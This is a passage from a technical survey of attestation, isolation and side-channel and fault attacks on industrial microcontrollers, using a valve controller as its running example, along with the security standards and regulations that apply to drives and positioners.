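Nᵢ identifies the i-th block that the processor executed. Suppose the checker has five blocks. A reads the command, B tests the pressure, C opens the valve, D refuses, and E returns. Only the paths A-B-C-E and A-B-D-E are legal, so the server computes their two final hashes in advance. The overflow produces the path A-C-E, whose hash matches neither.

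Loops would make the list far too long. A loop that runs 20 times and can take either of two paths each time has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. C-FLAT instead hashes each pass through the loop separately and reports each distinct hash with a count, so the server receives two hashes and two counts. The counts do not record the order of the passes, so an attack that only reordered them would go unnoticed.

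Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on a syringe pump controller with 13,000 instructions, which they ported to a Raspberry Pi 2. A tool rewrote the program so that every branch first enters code in the processor's secure part, which extends the hash. The path data in a report was at most 1,527 bytes for setting a dose and 1,179 bytes for moving the syringe. That is about 84 bytes per distinct loop path in both cases, so the report grows with the number of distinct paths, not the length of the run.

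They then attacked the pump in three ways. First, they strung together pieces of existing code to move the syringe without a command, which produced an unknown hash. Second, they changed the variable that holds the dose. Every branch was legal, but the dose determines how often one loop runs, so the loop count revealed the change. Third, they altered a table so that the program registered a key press that never happened, which a loop count also revealed. To detect the last two attacks, the server needs the ordered dose and the actual key presses.

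Some attacks leave the path unchanged. If the valve's pressure limit is in working memory and an attacker changes it from 6 bar to 60, the checker still follows the expected path, A-B-C-E, and opens the valve at 50 bar. Abera and colleagues place such attacks outside C-FLAT's scope. Storing the limit in program memory is a partial remedy, because RATA would record a change there and CASU would block it.

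The time C-FLAT adds depends on the number of branches. A pump took 1.2 seconds longer to deliver 0.5 ml, which hardly matters when the dose takes an hour. In a second test, on the temperature controller of a soldering iron, each pass through the control loop took 237 microseconds longer. A heater can tolerate that delay, but it is more than twice the period of a motor's current loop. Both tests also ran on a Raspberry Pi, which is much faster than a microcontroller.

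### Sending the path itself

The server can use a single hash to detect an illegal path but not to find where it went wrong, so an engineer would not know which bug to fix. The server also needs the list of legal hashes in advance. Other designs log the destination of every branch instead. The server replays the log against its own copy of the program and checks that each branch goes to a permitted place. It also records the return address at each call and checks that the matching return goes there. The server's work grows with the length of the log, not the number of possible paths.

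The logs grow quickly, though. Suppose the valve controller branches every 20 cycles and each log entry is a 2-byte address. At 8 MHz, it would produce 800 KB per second and fill 4 KB of working memory in 5 milliseconds. Sending one second's log over a 9,600-bit-per-second serial line would take 14 minutes. Logging only the checker is much more practical. If it takes 50 branches per command, the log is 100 bytes and takes a tenth of a second to send. *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (2025) proposes shrinking logs by predicting compact representations of the path.

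Hardware can do the recording without slowing the program, but the hardware is too large for the cheapest chips. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues compared three such designs. The smallest, LiteHAX, would roughly double the lookup tables of an MSP430 and add three times as many registers as the processor already has. It would also need 150 KB of memory, more than the 64 KB the processor can address.

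*Tiny-CFA* (2020) avoids this by building on APEX, and it needs no hardware beyond what APEX requires. Instead, the program runs extra instructions at every branch to record it, and APEX shows that this modified program ran and that nothing else changed its output.

In both C-FLAT and Tiny-CFA, ordinary software has to send the report, so a hijacked controller can just not send it, leaving the office with no log to analyse. *ACFA* (2023) changes the MSP430 so that hardware interrupts the program while the log is building up and runs trusted code that attests both the program and the log. If the server finds an attack, the compromised software can't prevent the repair phase that follows. *TRACES* (2024) guarantees delivery without custom hardware, on an Arm Cortex-M33 with TrustZone-M.

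Guaranteed delivery reduces availability. An attacker on the network can still discard messages, so the most a controller can do is hold back its program until the server confirms that it has the log. If the plant's network failed, the valve controller would stop too, which is acceptable only if the valve has a safe resting position.

### What the designs cost

The hardware figures below are additions to an unmodified MSP430. They include the hardware for VRASED, which RATA, CASU and APEX all depend on. VRASED also reserves about 2.3 KB of working memory.

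| Design | Added hardware | Time | Log or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATA with a clock | 26 lookup tables, 10 registers | None while the program runs; about 45 ms per report if nothing has changed | MAC and an 8-byte time |
| RATA without a clock | 70 lookup tables, 33 registers | Same | MAC and a 32-byte nonce |
| CASU | 99 lookup tables, 34 registers | None between updates; about 200 ms to check and install 734 bytes | One MAC per update |
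| Hristozov and colleagues | None on suitable 32-bit chips | 2.12 s for 1,011 KB at 80 MHz | Hashes and one signature |
| APEX | 302 lookup tables, 44 registers | None during the run; about 900 ms to measure 8 KB | MAC and the program's output |
| C-FLAT | None on chips with TrustZone | 237 µs per pass in the soldering iron | Up to 1,527 bytes in the syringe pump |
| Tiny-CFA | Same as APEX | Extra instructions at every branch | Grows with every branch |
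| ACFA | Custom monitor | Pauses to attest each part of the log | Grows with every branch |
| TRACES | None on chips with TrustZone-M | Pauses to deliver reports | Grows with every branch |

Small differences between the hardware figures mean little. The RATA, CASU and APEX papers report that VRASED adds 13, 43 and 60 lookup tables, respectively, to the same processor. These figures probably differ because of tool settings or versions. CASU adds 99 lookup tables to the bare chip and only 56 to VRASED, according to the table in the *CASU* paper, although the paper's text describes the 99 as an addition to VRASED.

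The valve controller could include the hardware for CASU or APEX, and its checker is short enough that every branch can be logged. Logging every branch in the other 31 KB of firmware is impractical, however, and on a chip without memory isolation, a hijacked network task can overwrite the checker's variables or move the valve directly while the checker is not running. Protecting the checker from the rest of the firmware, as TrustLite and Sancus do, would make it mostly unnecessary to know what that firmware is doing.

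## Attacks on the protecting hardware

Isolating the checker from the other 31 KB of firmware helps only if the isolating hardware works as its designers claim, and their claims don't cover some attacks. El Defrawy and colleagues exclude physical attacks on SMART, but suggest that a tamper-resistant coating or metal meshes that detect intrusion could protect against them. Koeberl and colleagues argue that the density of circuits on modern chips puts probing, key extraction and fault injection out of scope for attackers who want money. They also assume that TrustLite chips have defences against leaks through timing, power and electromagnetic emissions.

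Both assumptions look weaker today. Malware can exploit timing leaks without physical access to the chip, and researchers have carried out physical attacks on cheap commercial microcontrollers, including one that took about a day.

### Using interrupts as a stopwatch

Malware can learn how long a protected module's instructions take, even when memory rules keep it from reading the module's data. An MSP430 instruction takes one to several clock cycles, and the processor responds to an interrupt only after the current instruction finishes. *Nemesis* (Van Bulck, Piessens and Strackx, 2018) exploits this delay. Malware sets a timer to go off while a protected module is running, then measures how long the interrupt handler takes to start. The delay shows how long the interrupted instruction took.

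Suppose a module on the valve controller checks a maintenance PIN. After comparing a digit, it runs a one-cycle instruction if the digit is right and a four-cycle instruction if it is wrong. Malware that interrupts the module at that moment can tell whether the digit was right, even though it cannot read the PIN. *Beyond the Surface* (Van Bulck, 2024) gives the example of recovering keystrokes from a Sancus module in this way.

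Small processors have no caches, so their timing is more regular and a difference of one cycle is easy to measure. Designers had expected these processors to leak little, because cache behaviour leaks secrets on larger machines.

The Sancus group replied with a hardware change and a proof. If the interrupted instruction needs r more cycles, the processor waits a further

p = 6 − r

cycles before starting the handler, where 6 is the length of the longest instruction in the group's model. The delay is then the same for every instruction. The processor adds another delay when the module resumes, so that malware cannot get the same information from the module's total running time.

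The proof says that interrupts give an attacker no new way to learn a secret. Let T(s) be a module that holds the secret s, A an attacker who cannot interrupt it, and A′ one who can. Then

A[T(s₀)] ≡ A[T(s₁)] ⇒ A′[T(s₀)] ≡ A′[T(s₁)]

where ≡ means that the attacker cannot tell the two cases apart. A programmer who has made a module safe against A would not have to think about interrupts at all. The formal description of the two systems takes up about 35 pages, and the group wrote the proof by hand.

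### Where the proofs and the processors disagreed

In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) tested VRASED and this version of Sancus, both of which came with proofs. They found attacks on both, and every attack broke a property the designers had proved. Van Bulck counts more than 16 places where a model was wrong or incomplete.

*Bridging the Gap* (Busi, Focardi and Luccio, 2024) lists the differences between the Sancus model and the processor. The table shows five of them.

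| In the model | In the processor |
|---|---|
| No instruction takes more than 6 cycles | One takes 7 |
| Resuming a module takes a fixed time | The first instruction afterwards takes an extra cycle |
| Malware can resume an interrupted module only once | Malware can resume it repeatedly |
| An interrupt handler cannot restart the interrupted module | It can |
| Modules cannot access unprotected memory | They can |

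The padding cannot hide the 7-cycle instruction because it would have to last −1 cycles. The interrupt handler therefore starts one cycle late, which lets malware recognise the instruction. The last difference matters because malware can interrupt a module halfway through and check whether the module has already written to ordinary memory.

Other attacks used attacker abilities that the model did not include. When a DMA peripheral and the processor want the same memory in the same cycle, one has to wait. Malware can therefore have a peripheral read memory continuously and use the delays to work out when a protected module accesses memory. El Defrawy and colleagues had considered this contention in 2012 and concluded that it could not leak SMART's key. This seems right for SMART's own code, which has no conditional branches, but it doesn't cover a checker with branches that depend on a secret.

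VRASED's designers extracted their hardware model directly from the processor's source code, which leaves less room for mismatches between the two. They still missed a leak in the software that authenticates requests. That software compared the received tag with the correct one byte by byte and stopped at the first difference, so its running time revealed how many leading bytes were correct.

Bognar and colleagues published patches for the flaws, but they call the patches ad hoc and say they cannot rule out further vulnerabilities. They also warn that designs built on VRASED, including RATA and APEX, may have inherited the flaws.

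### Fixing the fixes

Busi and colleagues then automated the search for attacks. Their tool, ALVIE, runs sequences of actions by an attacker and a protected module on a cycle-accurate simulation of Sancus. It uses the results to build a state machine for each value of the secret, then checks whether an attacker could tell the machines apart. The experiments took between an hour and a couple of days on a server.

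ALVIE found six of the seven known mismatches in the original processor and confirmed that the patches had removed them. It could not test the seventh, which involves several modules. It also found two new leaks in the patched version. Sancus resets the chip when a module makes a forbidden memory access or asks for a reset. If only one branch of a module causes an immediate reset, malware can schedule an interrupt for that moment. The interrupt handler then runs only if the module took the other branch.

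The tool's guarantee is statistical. With the settings used, the chance that all four state machines are accurate enough is at least

(1 − 0.01)⁴ ≈ 96%

and in that case the check is correct with a probability of at least 96%. These figures assume that the tests represent the actions an attacker might take. A real attacker looks for the rare sequence that works, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It also covers only the kinds of action that the researchers listed.

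One proposed repair was to follow the formal model more closely by calling an exception handler instead of resetting the chip. Busi, Degano and colleagues showed in *Exceptions Prove the Rule* that this would not have been enough, because the model itself was wrong. In their example, a module takes one of two branches depending on a secret. The first branch runs two one-cycle instructions and then a forbidden four-cycle access, and the second makes a single forbidden six-cycle access. Both raise the exception after six cycles, so an attacker without interrupts cannot tell them apart. An attacker who triggers an interrupt as soon as the branch begins can, because the interrupt handler runs before the exception in the first branch, while the exception takes priority in the second.

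The repair starts the exception handler a fixed time after the forbidden instruction begins. The two branches now differ even without interrupts. This restores the proof's guarantee, because a programmer can find the leak without considering interrupts.

A computer-checked proof might have caught the error in the model, but it would not have caught the 7-cycle instruction, because a proof cannot check its own assumptions about the hardware. For the valve, a proof should count as strong evidence about the design but weaker evidence about the chip. Years of attacks on the actual processor can test those assumptions.

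### Forging a tag one piece at a time

VRASED's byte-by-byte comparison was replaced with secure_memcmp, a function that always reads the whole tag. *Wait a Cycle* (Van Dijck, Bognar and Van Bulck, 2025) found that this function's timing also leaks information. The function does less work per byte once it has found a difference, so in the paper's test a tag with no correct bytes took 60 cycles and a tag with one correct byte took 76. An attacker can also tell from the time whether a wrong byte was too high or too low.

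Malware can therefore find each byte by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, which takes about eight guesses. A 32-byte tag needs about 256 guesses, which would take less than 15 seconds at roughly 50 milliseconds per request.

Forging a request doesn't reveal the attestation key or let malware produce a false report. But it lets an attacker make the controller measure itself at will, which the check on requests should prevent. VRASED's counter could make the attack worse, because a forged request carrying the highest possible number would make the controller reject every genuine request after it.

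Van Dijck and colleagues found similar problems elsewhere:

- **In the compiler.** A recent MSP430 version of the GCC compiler turns a simple test of whether two 64-bit numbers are equal into several comparisons and stops at the first difference. Two authentication libraries for car networks rely on such tests. The older compiler supplied with Sancus does not introduce the leak.
- **In the Sancus hardware.** The circuit that checks tags compares 16 bits at a time and stops at the first mismatch. For a 128-bit tag, malware needs at most 8 × 65,536, or about 524,000, guesses instead of 2¹²⁸.

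Researchers used the hardware flaw to pass off a forged message as genuine in a system where protected modules on several devices exchange readings and commands. The attacker cannot choose what the message decrypts to, but random data may be enough if the receiver only tests whether a value is zero. On the valve controller, a forged message might lead a checker that relies on a remote sensor to open the valve, but a checker that reads its own pressure sensor would still refuse.

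Van Dijck and colleagues corrected the circuit by adding a one-bit register that stores a mismatch until the comparison ends, and the whole design shrank slightly, from 5,427 lookup tables to 5,407. Nobody can add this register to chips already in the field, so the module there would have to time the circuit and add its own delay, without revealing that delay through interrupts or memory traffic.

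A certifier who inspects the checker's binary should therefore examine its timing as well as its correctness. Van Bulck describes compilers that balance the two sides of a branch, using a profile of how long every instruction on the processor takes. Much of this work is unnecessary if the checker holds no secrets. Anyone watching the pipe can see whether it opened the valve, so the code that handles keys and tags needs the most care.

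### The shared bus on commercial chips

In 2024, Rodrigues, Oliveira and Pinto attacked Arm's TrustZone-M, the commercial counterpart of these designs. Their attack, BUSted, exploits waiting times on the bus, the shared connection between the processor, memory and peripherals. *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) explains that the malware uses peripherals to spy on the secure code. This matters on a single-core chip, where a peripheral can run at the same time as the secure code but the malware cannot.

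The attack worked on recent Arm chips running Trusted Firmware-M, the standard open-source secure software for them. A talk at the research institute INESC-ID included a demonstration on an emulated smart lock. Unlike Nemesis, the attack is practical on Cortex-M processors, and Rodrigues and colleagues expect that it can extend to the full range of microcontrollers. *BUSted Second Stop!* (Barbosa, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) describes work in progress on applying it to cryptographic software.

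Arm replied that TrustZone-M does not claim to prevent leaks from code whose branches or memory accesses depend on secrets, and that the same problem can affect any processor. Whoever writes the secure code therefore has to prevent these leaks. For a plant, "isolated by TrustZone-M" should mean that malware cannot directly read or change the checker's memory, though it may still learn something about the checker's secrets.

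### Glitches and lasers

Fault injection disturbs a chip's voltage, clock or surroundings so that it skips or garbles an operation. The simplest kind is a voltage glitch, a very short interruption of the power supply. The attacker needs physical access to the chip, but not necessarily an expensive laboratory.

Chip makers often defend against glitches by doing important things twice. For example, if a setting has to be in two registers, one skipped instruction leaves them inconsistent and the chip can stop. To test whether several glitches could defeat such checks, Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi (2023), in *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!*, built a device that produces a series of coordinated voltage glitches. They used it on four commercial chips with TrustZone-M. All four had settings that check each other, and two also had specific countermeasures against fault injection. The device took about a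 day on average to produce four successful faults in a row, and it broke the separation that protects secure memory. Boot software can add more checks, but it can't change how the circuit responds to a glitch.

Raspberry Pi held a public contest to test the security of its RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. The chip has TrustZone-M, signed boot, circuits that detect glitches, and one-time programmable memory for keys. Raspberry Pi put a secret in that memory in August 2024 and offered $10,000, later $20,000, to anyone who could extract it. In January 2025 it announced four winners and paid each of them the full prize. Hextree, a security company that Raspberry Pi had hired to examine the chip, found a fifth attack.

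| Attacker | Equipment | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Voltage glitch on the supply of the one-time memory | Restored debugging access and read the secret |
| Marius Muench | Voltage glitch during a restart | Ran unsigned code |
| Kévin Courdesses | Home-built laser aimed at an opened chip | Ran unsigned code |
| IOActive | Focused ion beam | Read stored bits directly from the silicon |
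| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | Bypassed boot protections |

Raspberry Pi released a revised chip in 2025 that addresses most of these attacks. The ion-beam attack is harder to prevent because it reads the memory cells themselves. Manufacturers can hinder it by arranging the stored bits so that imaging them does not reveal the key. The attack also requires far more expensive equipment than the others.

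The contest undermines TrustLite's economic argument, at least for chips in this price range. A $20,000 prize attracted several independent successful attacks in less than five months, and the owner of a chemical plant could gain much more than that from a valve that ignores its pressure limit. The winners may also have worked for recognition, so the prize is not a reliable estimate of what such an attack costs, but a determined operator could afford the cheaper methods.

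Courdesses's laser pulse made the boot code check one piece of data and the chip run another. If a similar fault even once made DICE measure the original Layer 0 but start a malicious one, the malicious code would receive the controller's genuine CDI.

### When the flaw is in the ROM

The server maker Oxide Computer Company chose NXP's LPC55S69 microcontroller as its root of trust and found two flaws in it. In 2021 it reported an undocumented circuit that can replace parts of the ROM's contents as the processor reads them. Manufacturers use such circuits to fix ROM bugs, but software could reach this one and use it to weaken the chip's protections. In 2022 Oxide reported a buffer overflow in the ROM code that handles firmware updates. The overflow let an attacker run code that NXP's signature check should have rejected.

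Attackers can exploit either flaw without a glitch or a laser. Where DICE is part of the boot ROM, the danger is code that runs before the chip locks the UDS. The first flaw shows that the contents of ROM, the one part of these designs that is supposed to be unchangeable, may not be as fixed as the manual suggests. Owners of existing chips can block access to the faulty functions, but repairing the ROM requires a new version of the chip.

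### One valve or every valve

How much a successful attack matters depends on what the secret opens. Suppose an attacker spends F on developing an attack and c on each device. If every valve controller has its own secret, faking the reports of N controllers costs

F + N × c

If they all share one secret, it costs only F + c. With an attack that takes a day per chip, compromising a plant with 1,000 valves would take 1,000 days if each controller had its own secret, but one day if they shared one. A controller should therefore hold no secret that is valid anywhere else. It can check firmware signatures with a public key, and the maker's private signing key should never be on the device. Anyone who steals that key from the maker can sign malicious firmware for every valve without opening a chip.

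Giving each device its own secret limits the damage only if extracting each secret takes substantial effort. If malware can exploit a ROM flaw over the network, an attacker can collect 1,000 different secrets almost as easily as one. Physical attacks don't spread this way, so a remotely exploitable bug in a shared ROM is more dangerous to a large plant than a laser attack.

Giving each device a separate secret also does little to stop an operator who wants to cheat on one valve. The operator needs to extract only one secret, and has the chip, the equipment and the time to do it. The inspector would then see a valid report from a known DeviceID. The operator might not even need to extract the secret, since they could replace the whole controller or bypass it.

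### What countermeasures cost and how they did

| Countermeasure | Price | Result in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch detectors | Included in the RP2350, at about $1 | All four prize-winning attacks succeeded |
| Repeated checks | A few registers or instructions | Four coordinated glitches, about a day on average |
| Physically unclonable function | Included in the LPC55S69 | No protection against flawed ROM code |
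| Separate security chip | $0.82 to $1.79 each by the thousand | Researchers extracted a key with about €10,000 of equipment |

Glitch detectors are worth having because they cost little, but each one monitors only part of the chip. Cullen glitched a supply that the RP2350's detectors did not monitor. Repeated checks raise the number of faults an attacker needs, and random delays between the checks should make the timing harder to find, but neither stops an attacker who can restart the chip thousands of times.

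A physically unclonable function derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences, such as those that determine the values memory cells take when the power comes on. No readable key remains in the chip when it is off, so this should help against direct reading of stored bits. But the key has to exist while the chip is using it, and code that runs during that time can reach it.

Tamper meshes are fine wires over the circuit that let the chip detect when someone cuts into it. They don't protect against voltage glitches, which an attacker applies through the power pins. Detecting an attack and erasing keys while the device is off takes power, so the valve controller would need a battery.

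Attacks can succeed even against security chips like those in bank cards, which combine several of these measures and are tested by independent laboratories. In 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, recovered a signing key from Infineon chips by recording their electromagnetic emissions. The flaw he exploited had been in Infineon's software for about 14 years and went unnoticed in around 80 certification evaluations. Infineon corrected the software, but many devices already sold could not receive the update.

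For the valve controller, a security chip would make the key harder to steal and would cost little compared with an industrial valve. It would not protect the checker from a glitch in the main processor. The money might be better spent on a microcontroller whose maker has invited attacks and published the results, and on a numbered seal that an inspector can check.

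## The controllers inside motors, valves and robots today

A plant rarely chooses the microcontrollers in its valves and motors. It buys finished equipment from a maker that picked the chip years earlier and may sell the same design for a decade. Whether a plant can get evidence from its equipment therefore depends on what makers have already built in.

### Inside a drive, a valve positioner and a robot joint

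A servo drive continually adjusts the current it feeds to a motor so that the motor reaches a commanded speed or position. Industry Today's *Siemens New SINAMICS S210 Next Generation Servo-drive* (2023) describes a typical range of drives, for motors from 50 watts to 7 kilowatts, and mentions a security chip but not the processors.

Danfoss, a Danish drive maker, gives more detail about its FC series of frequency converters. These mainly regulate a motor's speed, but a servo drive has to divide the same work. *Cybersecurity for Danfoss Drives* (Danfoss, 2025) describes a control card whose microcontrollers run two main programs, one that controls the motor and another that handles the user interface, inputs and outputs, and stored data. Optional cards connect the drive to an industrial network and have their own firmware. A hash of the second program alone would therefore not cover the code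 that controls the motor.

A technician updates an FC drive by putting it into a special boot mode and sending the new firmware over a serial connection. In this mode the drive has no security controls, and anyone connected can erase, rewrite or copy its memory. The drive cannot check a digital signature, and the PC software checks only that the firmware suits the hardware.

A smart valve positioner measures how far a valve has opened and adjusts the air pressure that moves it. Many positioners get both their power and their command signal from a current loop, a pair of wires carrying 4 to 20 milliamperes. At 4 milliamperes and about 10 volts, the positioner must run on roughly 40 milliwatts, which favours a small, slow microcontroller like the one in the valve example. Typically a single chip controls the valve's position and handles communication, with a modem circuit for HART, a protocol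 that sends data over the same wires at 1,200 bits per second.

At that speed, the 320-byte elliptic-curve report described earlier would take about 3 seconds to send, and the version with ML-DSA-44 signatures about 90 seconds. A 32 KB firmware image would take at least 5 minutes. So attestation over HART is possible with elliptic-curve signatures, but hardly practical with quantum-resistant ones unless the server already holds the certificates.

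Makers of commercial robot joints seldom publish their circuit diagrams, but the research joint that Ben Katz developed at MIT for Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot, is well documented. It uses a 180 MHz Arm Cortex-M4 with 512 KB of flash. This one chip runs the motor's current-control loop and communicates with the robot's main computer over a CAN bus, a network originally developed for cars. At 1 megabit per second, a 320-byte report would take only about 5 milliseconds to send. Signing the report is the bigger problem, because the current-control loop has to keep interrupting the computation.

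Drives and positioners commonly stay in service for 10 to 20 years. The International Federation of Robotics assumes a 12-year service life when it estimates how many industrial robots are in use. Much of the equipment plants will use in the late 2030s is therefore already on sale.

### Protection in chips on sale

The table shows one example of each kind of protection. MSP430 prices are for single chips in 2026, and security chip prices are per chip in quantities of a thousand. A dash marks a missing price.

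| Protection | Example | Working memory and flash | Price | Still needed for attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Raspberry Pi RP2040 | 264 KB, external flash | Just under $1 | Everything |
| Readout lock only | MSP430 family | 2 to 16 KB, 16 to 64 KB | $1.49 to $2.17 | A key that malware cannot read |
| Secure boot | STM32H753ZI | 1 MB, 2 MB | – | Signed evidence for the verifier |
| Secure boot and TrustZone-M | Raspberry Pi RP2350 | 520 KB, external flash | About 10 cents above the RP2040 | Attestation software and a certified key |
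| DICE support | Microchip CEC1702 | 480 KB, external flash | – | Layer 0 and a factory certificate |
| Separate secure element | Infineon authentication chips | Keys only | $0.82 to $1.79 extra | A trustworthy measurement |
| Separate TPM | Infineon TPMs | Keys and measurements | $2.11 to $3.80 extra | A trustworthy measurement |
| Open root of trust | OpenTitan | 128 KB, 1 MB | – | A way to measure the main processor |

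A readout lock stops someone with a cable from copying the program through the debugging port, but it does not stop malware already on the chip.

OpenTitan is an open-source security chip, so anyone can inspect its hardware design, unlike that of a closed chip. But it usually works alongside a main processor, and it would still need a way to identify the code that processor runs.

Price comparisons are difficult because protected chips usually have more memory and a faster processor too. The newer of the two Raspberry Pi chips cost about 10 cents more at its launch in 2024, but it also had nearly twice the memory. Adding a secure element to the $0.97 Arm chip mentioned in the first section would raise the cost of the chips by 85% to 185%. For a plant with 1,000 valves, that is $820 to $1,790, a small sum compared with the price of the valves. Redesigning the circuit board, installing keys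 at the factory and certifying the product again probably cost a maker more than the chips do.

DICE can also run on cheaper ordinary chips than the STM32H753ZI described earlier. *Establishing Unique Identity and Security for Cost-Sensitive Embedded Products*, an Electronic Design article by Dennis Mattoon, who chairs the Trusted Computing Group's DICE working group, describes a trial on STMicroelectronics' STM32 L0 family. Developers permanently disabled debugging and made the DICE code read-only. They used the chip's encryption circuit to compute 128-bit digests, which are too short for a 256-bit UDS under the current specification.

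### What TrustZone-M adds

TrustZone-M divides a microcontroller into a secure and a non-secure part. *High-end security features for low-end microcontrollers* (Meriac, 2017) describes it as an optional feature of Arm's Cortex-M23 and Cortex-M33 processors, so a chip with one of these processors may not have it. Secure code can access everything on the chip, while non-secure code can access only its own memory and peripherals. Non-secure code can enter the secure part only at marked entry points, so it cannot jump past a check in the secure code.

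Hardware filters also assign each peripheral to either the secure or the non-secure part. A valve maker could give the valve output and a timer to the secure part, and let the timer's interrupt take priority over non-secure ones. Malware in the network software could then neither move the valve directly nor stop the checker from running. TrustLite offers similar control but exists only as a research design, whereas makers can buy chips with TrustZone-M.

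The secure part is a single compartment unless it has its own memory protection unit, which Meriac lists as optional, with up to 16 regions. Without that unit, a bug in the secure part's update code could expose the checker and the attestation key.

TrustZone-M separates code but does not produce evidence of what code a device is running. Trusted Firmware-M includes a service that signs a caller's nonce together with measurements taken at boot. A manufacturer that already uses a TrustZone-M chip could therefore offer attestation without writing the core of it, but would still have to certify the keys, publish reference hashes and support the feature for the life of the product.

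### What drive makers sell

| Product | Protection of the firmware | IEC 62443-4-2 level |
|---|---|---|
| Danfoss FC series | Optional hash check at boot | SL 1, certified |
| Danfoss iC7 | Security chip, secure boot | SL 1, target |
| Rockwell PowerFlex 755T | Signed updates | SL 1 |
| ABB ACS880 with new control unit | Secure boot | Working towards SL 2 |

IEC 62443-4-2 is the main international standard for the security of industrial components. Its security levels range from SL 1, which protects against casual or accidental misuse, to SL 4, which protects against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

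The hash check in the FC drives resembles a measurement. The bootloader hashes the program, compares the result with a stored value, and signals the outcome with lights on the control card. According to Danfoss, the lights flash red if someone changed the firmware without updating the stored hash. If an attacker updates both, the drive starts normally. The check can detect damaged memory and careless tampering, but a remote verifier cannot rely on it.

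The iC7 drive is far better protected. Danfoss' *Cybersecurity for iC7-Automation Frequency Converters* (2025) says the drive runs only genuine firmware and has a security chip. A Danfoss product page adds that the drives use public key certificates to establish a secure identity. A device key, a certificate and a protected boot process are most of what a maker needs for attestation, but a certificate that identifies the drive doesn't show which firmware version it runs.

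Rockwell Automation's *Requirements for System Integrity* explains that the company's update software authenticates a signed file before sending it to the drive. An attacker would use different software, so this protects the plant only if the drive repeats the check. ABB advertises secure boot on its latest ACS880 drives.

None of these makers documents a way for a customer to send a drive a nonce and receive signed evidence of the firmware it is running. No valve or robot maker is known to sell equipment that supports this either. Some makers may use attestation privately, for example between equipment and their own cloud services, but that would not help an inspector check the equipment independently.

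### What IEC 62443-4-2 requires

The International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 62443-4-2 in 2019. Danfoss's compliance tables show which requirements begin at each level. Those that bear most directly on the firmware are:

| Level | Requirements that begin at this level |
|---|---|
| SL 1 | Check the integrity of firmware at boot; support updates |
| SL 2 | Check that boot software and updates are authentic; protect the maker's and the owner's roots of trust; identify the device to others; resist physical tampering |
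| SL 3 | Protect long-lived keys in hardware; report integrity violations automatically |
| SL 4 | Verify security functions during normal operation |

In the standard, "roots of trust" means the keys and data a device uses to check software. This is narrower than the meaning in SMART or DICE, where the term covers the hardware and code they rely on.

A buyer therefore cannot tell from an SL 1 certificate whether a drive rejects forged firmware. The table of products lists the FC drives and the iC7 at the same level, although only the iC7 rejects forged firmware. According to the SPS trade fair's article *cybersecurity complex yet essential*, the iC7's security chip can support levels up to SL 4, but the drive itself starts at SL 1.

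Even SL 4 does not require attestation. The closest requirements are that a component automatically report integrity violations and be able to give an inventory system information about itself. Neither requires evidence that a remote party can verify without trusting the device, so malware that controls the reporting software could leave a violation out.

Pressure to go beyond SL 1 is growing. *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) recommends SL 2 as the minimum for industrial components. Some customers ask for more, and DNV, which certifies ships, requires protection roughly equivalent to SL 3 for its most demanding cybersecurity class.

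### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including networked drives and positioners. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and the main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

The Act requires manufacturers to protect programs, commands and settings against changes that the user has not authorised, and to report any corruption of them. Manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities and distribute updates securely, normally for at least five years. This period should be longer for products that people can reasonably expect to use for longer, such as most industrial equipment. The Act does not explicitly require secure boot, but it would be hard to protect programs against malware without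 something similar. It does not require remote attestation.

The phrase "not authorised by the user" means the requirement protects the plant's operator from outsiders. If the operator itself installs valve firmware without the checker, the change is authorised, because the operator is the user. Another law, a contract or the plant's operating licence would have to require the checker if an inspector needs evidence against the operator.

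Manufacturers usually show compliance with such a law by following a harmonised standard. *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment from CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, is intended for this purpose. The version that CENELEC circulated for comment in February 2026 replaces the separate chapters for embedded, host and network devices with general requirements for all components, including requirements for roots of trust and boot integrity. It also adds a method for evaluating each requirement, which might make certificates from different laboratories easier to compare. Manufacturers that follow the final version could use it as evidence of compliance once the European Commission cites it.

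Products already on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the main requirements unless somebody substantially modifies them. A valve controller sold in November 2027 could therefore still be running in 2047 without ever having to meet those requirements.

### PISTIS: protection without new hardware

For old equipment, adding the protection in software requires the least new hardware. *PISTIS* (Grisafi, Ammar and colleagues, 2022) does this for the MSP430 by putting a trusted program in flash memory and preventing other software from reaching that program or its keys.

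SMART does this by checking the program counter in hardware. PISTIS checks every new application before installing it:

1. A modified compiler replaces each instruction that could reach an unsafe address with a call to a safe version in the trusted program.
2. The trusted program receives the application and examines its instructions. If an instruction has a fixed address, the trusted program checks that the application may use that address.
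3. If it finds any unsafe instruction, it erases the application.
4. While the application runs, each safe version checks the address before using it, and resets the chip if the address is forbidden.

The network software on the valve controller may jump to an address held in a register. The compiler cannot know that address in advance, so it replaces the jump with a call to a safe version, which jumps only if the address lies between the lower and upper limits of the application's memory. The compiler does not have to be trusted, because the controller repeats the check itself.

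MSP430 instructions vary in length, so an attacker might jump into the middle of a long instruction, where the remaining bytes form a forbidden one. PISTIS therefore marks permitted destinations with two instructions that do nothing, and its safe version of a jump checks for this marker first. The marker can also occur by accident inside other instructions, but the verified code that follows it is still safe to execute.

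PISTIS also checks the addresses given to the DMA controller, and it saves and clears the registers when an interrupt arrives during trusted code. The prototype needs no new hardware because it uses two protections the MSP430 already has, a locked area for the keys and a password that controls writing to flash. A chip without such protections would need more software checks and would run more slowly.

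Grisafi and colleagues tested 13 applications. On average, the programs took up 41% more memory and ran 53% longer, but the slowdown ranged from 0.17% to 127%. A program that mostly waits for a serial line barely slows down, while one that copies data or multiplies numbers can take twice as long. Computing a MAC over 64 kB takes 7.4 seconds at 8 MHz, so 32 KB would take about 3.7 seconds, close to VRASED's time. Interrupts can continue during the measurement, which seems safe for program memory because the application cannot write there.

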